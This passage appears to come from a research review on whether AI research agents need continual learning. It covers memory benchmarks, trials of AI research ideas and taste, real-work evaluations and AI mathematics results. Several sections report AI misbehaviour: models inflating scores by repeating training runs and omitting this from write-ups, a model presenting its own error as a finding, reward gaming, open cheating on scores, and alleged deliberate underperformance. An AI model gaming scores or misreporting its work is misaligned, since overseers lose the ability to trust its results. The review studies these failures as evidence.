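They also tested whether the content of the notes matters. On a series about energy forecasting, some agents received notes from earlier problems in the same series, others received notes from an unrelated series, and others got none. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated notes improved the final results by about as much as the relevant ones. The improvement probably came from general advice about running experiments, or simply from being prompted to be methodical. The evidence is limited, since this was a single series with one run for most comparisons, but it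 suggests that a test comparing notes only with no notes may attribute improvement to lessons the agent never used.

### Whether weight updates carry more than notes

Lenton and colleagues finally tested the agents on 100 new puzzles. These used the same 160 basic operations as the earlier puzzles, so an agent that had noted those operations might have solved the new ones more efficiently. None of the agents that relied on notes showed a measurable gain in efficiency. Even the programs and notes that GLM had built up while solving 98% of the earlier puzzle instances did not help Qwen.

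Training Qwen's weights did help. After each round, Lenton and colleagues trained a small adapter to imitate what GLM would have done in the situations Qwen had reached. Qwen then saved 57% on fresh versions of the old puzzles and 29% on the new ones. When it learned from two users' puzzles instead of one user's, the saving on new puzzles rose to about 40% and stayed there with four users.

This is the best experimental support so far for the idea that weights can store something that notes cannot, which Byrnes argued on theoretical grounds. But a stronger model with expert instructions showed Qwen what to do at each step, so Qwen did not learn this skill from its own experience alone. Attempts to train it without a teacher failed. Some of the gain came from learning to operate the agent software. Before training, Qwen solved 31 of the 100 new puzzles without the software and 18 with it.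 After training, it solved between 47 and 52 with the software.

Notes worked much better in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, where tasks shared a code library or a database, so a specific fact from one task could help with the next. In the puzzle experiment, the new puzzles shared no specific facts with the old ones. Notes may be enough when the next task needs a known fact, while updating the model's weights may matter more when it needs a general skill. Two experiments with small models cannot establish this, but it fits the rest of the evidence fairly well.

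*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight update methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B, and finds that no method was best in every test. In one test, the model had to learn tool use, finance and biology in turn. The only method that left it at or above its starting level in all three was a form of self-distillation, which uses the previous version of the model as a teacher to restrain the new one. Methods that compress the context kept results fairly flat and taught the model little.

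A second test used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and included unchanged facts to check for forgetting. The restraint of distillation methods was a disadvantage here because it made outdated facts hard to replace. Reinforcement learning adapted best, but it was sensitive to errors in the reward. In a third test, the agent's own actions altered the situation it faced next. A written playbook and fine-tuning both beat the original model at every task length, though success still fell as the tasks got longer.

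A biology project involves all of these changes. The biologist learns new techniques, drops a theory that proves wrong, and deals with the consequences of her earlier choices. An agent doing the same would probably need several kinds of update and a way to choose between them.

### How stored lessons go wrong

The simplest failure is that a useful note never reaches the model. In the puzzle test, GLM had written down a rule for every puzzle, but the software showed it only six notes per session and picked them before receiving the puzzle. GLM received the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a puzzle returned. With GPT-6 Luna, the same software kept a note for later sessions only if the agent marked it as global, and the agent never did. Another program loaded its notes every time, but they contained only general advice.

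A better search or a clearer instruction would fix many of these faults, and the large savings that followed explicit guidance are evidence of that. We can therefore infer little from these faults about what frozen models can learn in principle. But they matter to anyone who uses the software today, because a laboratory might assume that its agent is learning when the agent isn't reading its notes.

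Agents also apply lessons where they don't belong. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), agents repaired code over 12 rounds in which several families of task kept returning. A lesson from one family could make an agent worse at another. When agents saw only the lessons from the family they were working on, their average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816, though the lessons themselves were unchanged. In a larger set of 27 paired runs, agents with a single shared memory did no better than agents that never updated theirs. Agents whose lessons were separated by family scored 0.063 higher than the first group and 0.055 higher than the second.

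Sorting lessons by type of task works when someone knows the types in advance. Research problems aren't labelled by type, and useful ideas often come from other fields. A memory that shows only lessons from the same type of task would block those ideas along with the harmful lessons.

Sometimes the misplaced lesson is in a tool the agent wrote. Froger and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a script to fetch a user's contacts ten at a time and stop at 130. The script stayed on disk, and the agent reused it in later tasks regardless of how many contacts the user had. Across 1,574 runs, agents whose scripts had a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for agents whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. A person can make this mistake too, but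 may remember taking the shortcut.

Stale beliefs are harder to deal with because they were correct when the agent learned them. Halfway through the database questions in *Continual Learning Bench*, a migration renames tables and changes the format of some columns. An agent that only adds to its notes then has both the old and new names, possibly with more entries supporting the old ones. It may do worse than an agent with no memory, which has to look at the database afresh. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs even after receiving feedback that their answers were wrong.

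Letting the model rewrite its notes as it goes does not reliably solve this. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that kept revising their general lessons as new experience arrived scored 17 to 38 points lower than agents that drew their lessons from all the experience at once. Each revision builds partly on the last, so an error or lost detail can carry through to all the later ones. A laboratory could reduce the damage by keeping the original records and occasionally rebuilding the lessons from them.

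Agents can also do worse when they keep their full history in context. Froger and colleagues enlarged the context window to a million tokens so that agents could see up to 900,000 tokens of their own history on the programming tasks. Success rates were lower than in fresh sessions for all three models, by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek. Full histories gave good results in *Continual Learning Bench*, probably because its problems were chosen so that experience with one would help with others, whereas much of a long programming session is irrelevant to the next bug.

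### Newer models or better memory

If agents were getting better at learning, newer models should gain more from memory than older ones on the same test. The research problems from Qin and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column measures how early an agent found good solutions.

| Model | Final score with memory wiped | Change in final score with memory | Change in search score with memory |
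|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |

The newer models are clearly better when they start without memory, but adding memory did not improve their final results. Sonnet 4.6 with memory reached about 78, below Opus 5 without it, so on these tasks replacing the model helped more than letting the old one accumulate experience. That supports the view that new versions can partly make up for poor learning on the job. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of a newer version, because Opus is also a larger model than Sonnet. A strong agent may also have little to gain from memory on problems that take half an hour.

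*Continual Learning Bench* adjusts for how much room each model has to improve, and it shows no advantage for newer models either. With the full history in context, Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% and the slightly later Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, well below the 16.4% of the older and cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. In the bank test, however, the stronger model benefited more from corrections: Claude Sonnet 5 achieved about 20% of its possible improvement, compared with 11% for the weaker Mistral Large. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, so they could have missed a recent change in the trend.

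The software around a model makes a large difference to its results. *Continual Learning Exam* tested six models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. When allowed a second submission, the models passed an average of 28.17% of assignments in Hermes-Agent and 16.75% in OpenClaw. That gap is a little wider than the gap between the best and worst models within Hermes-Agent. Some of the difference between the programs must come from features unrelated to memory, such as how each program handles files.

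*SCLATE* (2026), which tests ten models with ten combinations of software and memory, isolates the effect of memory better. For all ten models, every combination with memory beat the same software without it, a more favourable result than in most of the other tests. But adding a separate memory system to the built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. No single memory system was best for every model, so a developer has to choose one that suits the model.

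Training can also improve how a model handles its own history. Froger and colleagues trained one version of Muse Glimmer-30B on single office tasks and another on long continuous sessions of them. They then tested both on programming, which neither had been trained on. The version trained on single tasks did 21.9 points worse in continuous sessions than in fresh ones, while the version trained in long sessions did only 6.0 points worse. The latter had also learned to run more tests on its code instead of relying on memory.

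So developers can train a model before release to be better at using experience, even though it is frozen afterward. Most models have had little of this training, which may explain why newer ones are much more capable but don't gain more from memory. If so, progress could be fast once developers prioritize it. But the experiment only narrowed a loss, and did not produce an agent that became more successful the longer it worked.

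### What the tests leave out

The research problems in *Continual AutoResearch* lasted 30 minutes each, in series of three to five. The bank agent had four attempts at each task, and the puzzle agent saw 200 puzzles in all. *Continual Learning Exam* is longer, but its agents had under 103 hours of active running time in total. A researcher in the third year of a project draws on thousands of hours of work, and small errors in memory have much longer to build up. None of these tests could show lessons that emerge only over many months, such as which kinds of idea tend to fail after a promising start.

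Nearly all the tasks also have answers that a program or a checklist can grade. This makes the comparison with a wiped agent possible, but it favours lessons that are easy to record in notes, such as a table name or a bank's policy. Gradable answers also give the agent clearer feedback than research usually does. Tablan and colleagues' results suggest that this feedback matters a lot, since the gains shrank by more than half when the agent was told only whether it had succeeded.

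The tests mostly compare agents with other agents, so they don't show how far agents fall short of people. An experimenter can't wipe a person's memory, but could give the same task from late in the series to people who had done the earlier tasks and to equally able newcomers. If the experienced group did only slightly better, a 25% gain for an agent would look respectable. If they did far better, that would confirm what Patel noticed about his editors.

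Above all, the designers choose the problems. Even in *Continual AutoResearch*, an agent receives a data set and a measure of success, and decides only how to score well. The tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* are professional assignments with fixed requirements. None of these experiments measures whether months of experience improve an agent's choice of research questions.

A test could have two identical agents choose from the same list of possible projects, one with a year of records from earlier research and the other with none. A laboratory would then carry out the projects they chose. But if experience raised the success rate from 20% to 30%, a reliable comparison would need nearly 300 projects from each agent, and each project might last years. A quicker version could ask the agents which of several experiments to run next within a project, where results come back in days. This would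 test only everyday judgement, but an experimenter could repeat it often enough to learn something about whether experience helps.

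## Trials of AI research ideas and judgement

To find out whether AI picks good projects, a laboratory would have to carry them out, which few can afford. Researchers at Stanford University have done this on a small scale, in two studies that began in 2024. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and two colleagues recruited over 100 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The specialists wrote new project ideas and reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had produced them. They rated the AI ideas more novel than the specialists' ideas but slightly less feasible.

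The follow-up took far more work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, assigned ideas from both sources at random to 43 expert researchers. Each spent over 100 hours carrying out an idea and wrote a four-page paper on the results, which other experts reviewed blind. The AI ideas lost more than the experts' ideas on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps how research projects develop from question to result, lists the average changes on the ten-point scale:

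| Change from proposal to finished project | AI ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness as proposals, against 4.83 for the experts' ideas. As finished projects they scored 4.13 against 4.78, though that difference could easily be chance. So the study shows that the AI ideas looked better than they were, but not that they were worse than the experts' ideas.

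Proposals and results can rank differently because readers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work, while readers of the finished paper can look at the numbers. For example, a proposal to make a chatbot more truthful by having it debate itself in three languages might sound new, but nobody could tell from two pages that the method would take thirty times as long as the usual one and do no better. Reviewers of finished work also notice weak tests and missing comparisons, which can't appear in a proposal because the experiments haven't been run.

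The way the AI system chose its ideas may have made the drop larger. It generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates and had a model rank the rest in a tournament. Picking the most attractive of many candidates favours ideas that look better than they are. If half of the variation in how ideas look comes from real quality and half from wording and luck, the winner will on average lose half of its apparent lead over the average idea once somebody tries it. The experts' ideas were not selected this way. But this explains the drop only if the reviewers liked the same surface features as the model.

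The experts' steadier scores may reflect years of failed experiments, which teach people what tends not to work. If so, this partly supports the claim that original work needs continual learning. But the AI system had no way to learn from experimental results. Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict how experiments will turn out, which a developer could do before release. They also suggest using results to revise the ideas, which can happen within a single project while the weights stay fixed. Continual learning is therefore only one way to provide the feedback the system lacked.

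### Problems that come with a score

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, which describes an experiment in which the agents did get feedback. The agents worked on ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models, such as deceiving or flattering users. A benchmark measured each failure, so an agent could try a remedy, look at the score and try something else. For all ten failures, the agents found methods that improved the scores without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the experimenters had held back, in simulated multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

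Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because eight hours is a very short time for research and a person cannot run many experiments in that time.

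Agents did no better when the experimenters gave them the researchers' ideas as a starting point, and this result is harder to explain away. The experts' sense of where to begin seems to have helped little on a measurable problem with quick feedback, perhaps because an agent that can test many ideas soon finds out which are bad. The work did not require the agents' weights to change, so it is a good counterexample to the claim that research inherently needs continual learning. But it covers only one kind of research, in which people had already decided which failures mattered and built the benchmarks to measure them.

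Agents did much worse when the research group Epoch AI asked them to invent a new training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access to develop a method that would beat a strong existing one. Their results were compared with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, apparently by copying older methods. The figure fell to 15% after adjusting for work outside the rules and for the fact that Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

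Both models then inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

More experience might not prevent the misleading reports, because the models' reasoning included the fact that repeats would inflate the scores. A model that learned continually from the same scores might get better at inflating them. Cursor's coding model similarly learned to send invalid commands when that avoided a penalty. Poor training aims and weak checking explain the misleading reports better than the lack of continual learning does.

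Epoch AI also tested whether models could reproduce the SDPO results without having to come up with the idea. Newer models had apparently memorised the SDPO paper during training, but they still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the method without naming it. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but gave up after several bad experiments. Fable 5 also failed to match the original results when the experimenters gave it the paper's text. At least part of the difficulty therefore lies in carrying ideas out. A person might persist after a few bad runs because she remembers earlier projects that started badly, but the models' problem may simply have been that they were poor at finding the fault in their code. The test covers one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

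It can be hard for people to tell which kind of run they are looking at. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three cases from the organisation Arcadia Impact, where a single run by AI agents produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read the logs often got the wrong impression. When told to raise a score, the agents sometimes cheated openly and sometimes raised it honestly but missed the point of the question. Handing the checking to another model is not yet safe either. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that researchers cannot trust an automated reviewer on its own, and that computing power is not the bottleneck.

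### Choosing between proposals

An agent can use a benchmark score to check whether a remedy worked, but the score doesn't show which failure to study next. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgement of what to study by asking them which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

The experimenters collected 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have prompted them. They discarded the poor questions, added some of their own, and had the model write three new proposals for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each set independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

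Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only cases in which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. For the 92 pairs of proposals that remained, they estimate that other researchers agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time. Several otherwise very capable models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did little better or worse than chance.

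With only 92 pairs, luck matters a lot. If a model is right with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{92}} \approx 0.051$$

The 95% interval for Fable 5's true rate is about 50% to 70%, or about two standard errors either way. Baig and colleagues could check the human estimate on 85 of the pairs, which gives a range of roughly 68% to 86%. The human estimate is 17 points higher than Fable 5's, with a range of about 4 to 30 points.

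That calculation treats the pairs as independent, but they contain only 50 different proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs. If the 92 pairs were only as informative as 50 independent ones, the gap could be anywhere from about −1 to 35 points. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, and if 19 people answered by tossing coins, the highest score would average about 60%. Fable 5 probably did a little better than chance, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and rose similarly when it scored proposals one at a time, but the ranking of the models is very weak evidence of which ones judge proposals better.

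Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. These results do not establish that judgement got worse, because a model that guesses will score below 50% about half the time. Only a score under about 40% would be hard to attribute to luck. Distinguishing a model with a true rate of 60% from one with 65% would take well over a thousand pairs. No model has yet shown that it can match the researchers on this test, even as other abilities have improved greatly.

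If a model really did score below chance, reversing its choices would beat a coin flip. This would suggest that the model had a consistent preference that researchers don't share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. He also warns that it sometimes deliberately underperforms. Either habit could lower its score even if it didn't lack experience on the job, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

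Better instructions or training might fix two of the faults that Baig and colleagues identified, and neither fix seems to require months of experience. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Models also gave too much weight, against their instructions, to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. With that question removed, they improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time.

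Baig and colleagues also put examples of the researchers' preferences into the models' context, a test that bears directly on whether a frozen model can acquire taste from a record of other people's decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol improved, but Opus 5 did not. The models' explanations showed them using crude shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. This fits the view that taste is hard to pass on through context, but the examples were noisy. The experimenters did not train any model's weights on the examples, so nobody knows whether training would have worked better.

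The researchers' judgements are an uncertain standard. A reader of *TASTE* pointed out on the forum LessWrong that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that Fable used little text for its reasoning and could not search the web. Nobody carried out the proposals. The Stanford studies showed how far expert opinion of a proposal can differ from opinion of the finished work, so a model could disagree with these researchers and still be right, although there is no evidence that it is.

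To avoid relying on expert preferences, *TastyBench* asks models to predict which papers will gather citations fastest. Models were quite bad at this, but the test's developers doubt that citations are a good measure of research taste. Work that changes a field may gather citations more slowly than work on a fashionable topic. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) describes earlier findings that AI reviews of papers focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do.

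### Whole tasks at a research organisation

Judging a pair of proposals takes minutes, but most research work involves long tasks with many small decisions. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, the study of AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the background material that a new employee would receive. It got one attempt at each task and no help.

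People graded the results against a list of what Epoch AI would require of an employee. In the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but an editor would have rejected or returned every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against reading the score as 65% of the way to automation, because the unmet requirements may be the hard ones.

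In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra designed a test of other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own error had caused them.

Experience teaches people to suspect such results, but a new graduate would probably catch this one by reading a few of the failed runs, so the failure looks more like poor checking than a lack of accumulated intuition. A design task supports the case for continual learning somewhat better. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after receiving many examples of the organisation's graphics, while one of the organisation's designers produced a clean one. Hong and colleagues found that models were generally weak at picking up patterns from examples, which is close to Patel's complaint when he compared models with his editors.

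By November, Hong (2026) had tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and still none of the six met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

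The difference between the two leading models is the most useful clue to the causes. They were 17 points apart on real work, even though they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results and neither learns continually. Something else must explain the gap, most likely how their developers trained them. Fable's score also rose by 17 points between two versions released within months of each other, so its developer clearly had ways to improve this kind of work before release. The exact size of that increase is uncertain because the two rounds may have differed in their tasks or grading.

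Some of the remaining gap may well exist because the models had not learned on the job. They had a new employee's briefing, but graders held them to the standard expected of established staff. Few new employees would meet that standard on their first attempt, though their managers would expect them to after a few months of corrections. A second round on the same kind of task, with the first round's corrections in the model's notes, would show how much of the gap this explains. The model's habit of preferring its own work could interfere, since a model that thinks its cluttered chart is better may write a note recommending it.

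METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress on technical tasks by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR estimates that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

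On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. They are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which counts against the idea that progress is confined to tasks that are easy to score. A person who works on a task for 27 hours learns a good deal about it, so a model that finishes the same task must be making up for its fixed weights, whether through its context, its notes or what it knew beforehand.

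But time horizons reflect little of the value of long experience, because they compare AI with people who are new to a project. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, it found that contractors who were new to a body of code took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as its regular maintainers. A task that takes a skilled newcomer 27 hours might take someone who knows the project well only a few. Still, an AI that works quickly and cheaply enough could be worth using even if it never understands the code as well as a maintainer does.

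### How alike the ideas are

A model that produces good ideas could still be a poor substitute for a community of scientists if it kept repeating the same ones. In the 2024 Stanford study, only about 200 of the 4,000 short ideas generated for a topic were distinct. Reviewers who see only the few best ideas can easily miss this repetition.

Models from different companies also give similar answers. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. The researchers called this similarity an "artificial hivemind". Poets also compare time to a river, but a group of poets would presumably offer more than two ideas.

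*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* compares the range of research ideas that models propose with the range found in published papers. This comparison suits a laboratory that wants a varied set of projects, but published papers leave out many of the ideas people had, because they include only work that people finished and got past reviewers.

The largest trial of AI agents as a research community supports the same conclusion. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on open language models, and shared their data and code. They reviewed each other's work, exchanged about 9,500 messages and founded a journal. People chose the topics and supplied the equipment but were not supposed to write code or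 edit papers.

Maier reports that the agents checked work reliably when they ran the code. Of the 62 in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected mistakes in their own studies before publishing them. The agents came up with few new ideas, even though they had twelve weeks of shared records to build on, far more than most tests of memory allow. This is mild evidence that an archive alone does not lead to originality. But about two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and the laboratories had set the topics, so the agents had less variety to start with than 936 people would.

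In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a model on the data and code behind 4,452 published articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, and in 496 it made a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy. In 923 it developed a new extension that fitted the article's aims and assumptions. No group of economists would attempt new work on that scale. But each article had already supplied the question, and an extension that keeps to the original assumptions will not replace those assumptions.

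Lack of variety matters for judgement as well as ideas. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that research agents share weights, training methods and data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose nine judges are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote will be right about 73% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time if they all make the same errors. In the second case the vote will always be unanimous, which may look much more convincing than a split vote.

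Continual learning might help here. Two biologists who trained together will have different hunches ten years later because they have had different failures, but copies of a frozen model start every session the same. If each copy could learn from its own projects, the copies might develop usefully different ideas. Developers could also seek variety by training models on different material or rewarding unusual ideas, but so far they have mostly rewarded the answers that graders like best. Jiang and colleagues found that even models with different weights gave similar answers, which suggests that shared data and training aims account for a good part of the problem.

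### Trials of creative work

Professional creative work has fewer checkable answers than software, and AI's results depend heavily on the task. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, the projects came from Upwork, and most are multimedia work because graders had to be able to judge the output by looking at it. The graders compare an agent's work with the freelancer's. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard in late 2025, and that the figure was still under 5% in mid-2026.

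Those results predate the strongest current models. They are also weak evidence about continual learning, because freelancers hired for a single job don't have months of experience with that client either. Freelancers do have years of practice at their trade, but many of the agents' failures were more basic. According to a comment below the article by Hong and colleagues, 45.6% of the failures were due to poor quality and 35.7% to incomplete or malformed work. Agents would avoid some of these failures if they opened their own files before sending them.

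A newer model did much better in one informal trial. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. From that one request, it produced a video with a twist ending, which he thought showed creativity, judgement and playfulness at the level of a human expert. This is one person's opinion of one piece, and the model was free to choose something it could do well, whereas a client usually wants something in particular.

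AI also judges design unreliably. Full Bleed's *A designer-annotated benchmark for judging AI graphic design* describes a separate data set also called TASTE, in which two groups of five professional designers rated images from four AI systems on nine criteria, such as typography and layout. Scores from the AI models that companies commonly use to rate images did not agree with the designers' ratings. If developers train image systems to score well with those models, the systems will learn the wrong taste, and more learning of the same kind would reinforce it.

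The clearest test of whether updating a model's weights matters in creative work comes from fiction. In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had several AI models and writers with graduate training in creative writing imitate the styles of 50 award-winning authors in short passages. When the models worked from instructions and examples in their context, expert readers who didn't know the source strongly preferred the human writers' passages. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, such readers preferred the AI passages for both style and quality.

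So changing the weights gave the model a skill that examples in the context window had failed to convey. This supports Byrnes's view that weights can hold knowledge that notes cannot, in a field where people often think the knowledge can't be put into words. It also shows a way around the inability to learn continually, since the developer trained the model in advance and it learned nothing while writing. However, the task was imitation, and an author's complete works exist only after the author has found a style. The experiment does not show that a model could develop a new one.

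## What AI discoveries in mathematics show

AI models made many new discoveries in mathematics in 2026, which is very different from imitating an author's style. If a model with fixed weights solves an important open problem without drawing on earlier projects, that kind of original work doesn't require continual learning. How much a case proves depends on who chose the problem, who had the main idea, what else people contributed, and what carried over from one attempt to the next.

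### Erdős's unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when $n$ points lie on a flat surface. A square grid with unit spacing gives about $2n$ pairs. Erdős got more pairs by using longer distances in the grid. Since 65 equals both $1^2 + 8^2$ and $4^2 + 7^2$, a grid point far from the edge has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$. Shrinking the grid until that distance equals one unit gives about $8n$ pairs. Using $\sqrt{1{,}105}$ instead gives about $16n$.

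With well-chosen numbers, the count grows as $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$, where $C$ is a constant. The term $C/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's arrangements have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

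Erdős's grid works because of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a + bi$, in which 65 splits into factors that can be combined in several ways. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems that produce many more differences of length one. Number theorists already knew the tools for proving that such systems exist, but were very surprised that these tools could settle a question about points on a plane.

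Erdős chose the problem, and OpenAI's staff included it in a collection for testing a general-purpose model. The model found the main idea. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that people substantially improved the result within weeks. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing, a measurement that makes sense only if each attempt starts afresh. Nothing in its account suggests that the model relied on memories of earlier work.

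Arul Shankar, a number theorist quoted by OpenAI, said the paper shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom, who contributed to the explanatory paper, asked whether the proof had improved anyone's understanding of discrete geometry and answered "a moderated yes". Both can be right, because finding that a theory from one field solves a problem in another is original work, but it uses concepts that people already developed.

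### New methods from a single prompt

OpenAI released a much larger batch of results on 6 October. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, counts 372 of them in his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from one prompt to one agent. An agent that works this way has no earlier sessions of its own to learn from.

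The most famous of these results is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Suppose thousands of items each need one of many colours, and each rule links two items so that the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, a computer can easily find it by guessing one item's colour and following the links. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes extremely hard once a few rules can fail. With enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell a case where 99% of the rules can hold together from one where only 1% can, so a fast method for doing this would also solve a huge range of other problems that seem intractable.

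Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. She told Aaronson, her husband, that the AI's proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code". A code turns a short message into a long, highly redundant string, and a test reads a few places in the string to check that it is a valid encoding. Researchers build proofs of hardness from such codes and tests. Moshkovitz would have expected the "long code" or the "short code", but the proof uses what she described as a crazy recursive construction. She also found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI's help.

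Byrnes predicted that a frozen model could not form really new concepts. The code is the clearest evidence against that prediction so far, because it is a new method that a model devised for a purpose and used successfully. But a concept in the fuller sense is one that other people come to think with, and on 7 October hardly anyone understood the proof. Moshkovitz still suspects that there is a more natural proof that uses a code people already know.

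People were making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, an MIT expert on the conjecture, began hearing rumours of the AI proof on 11 September, and that three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result.

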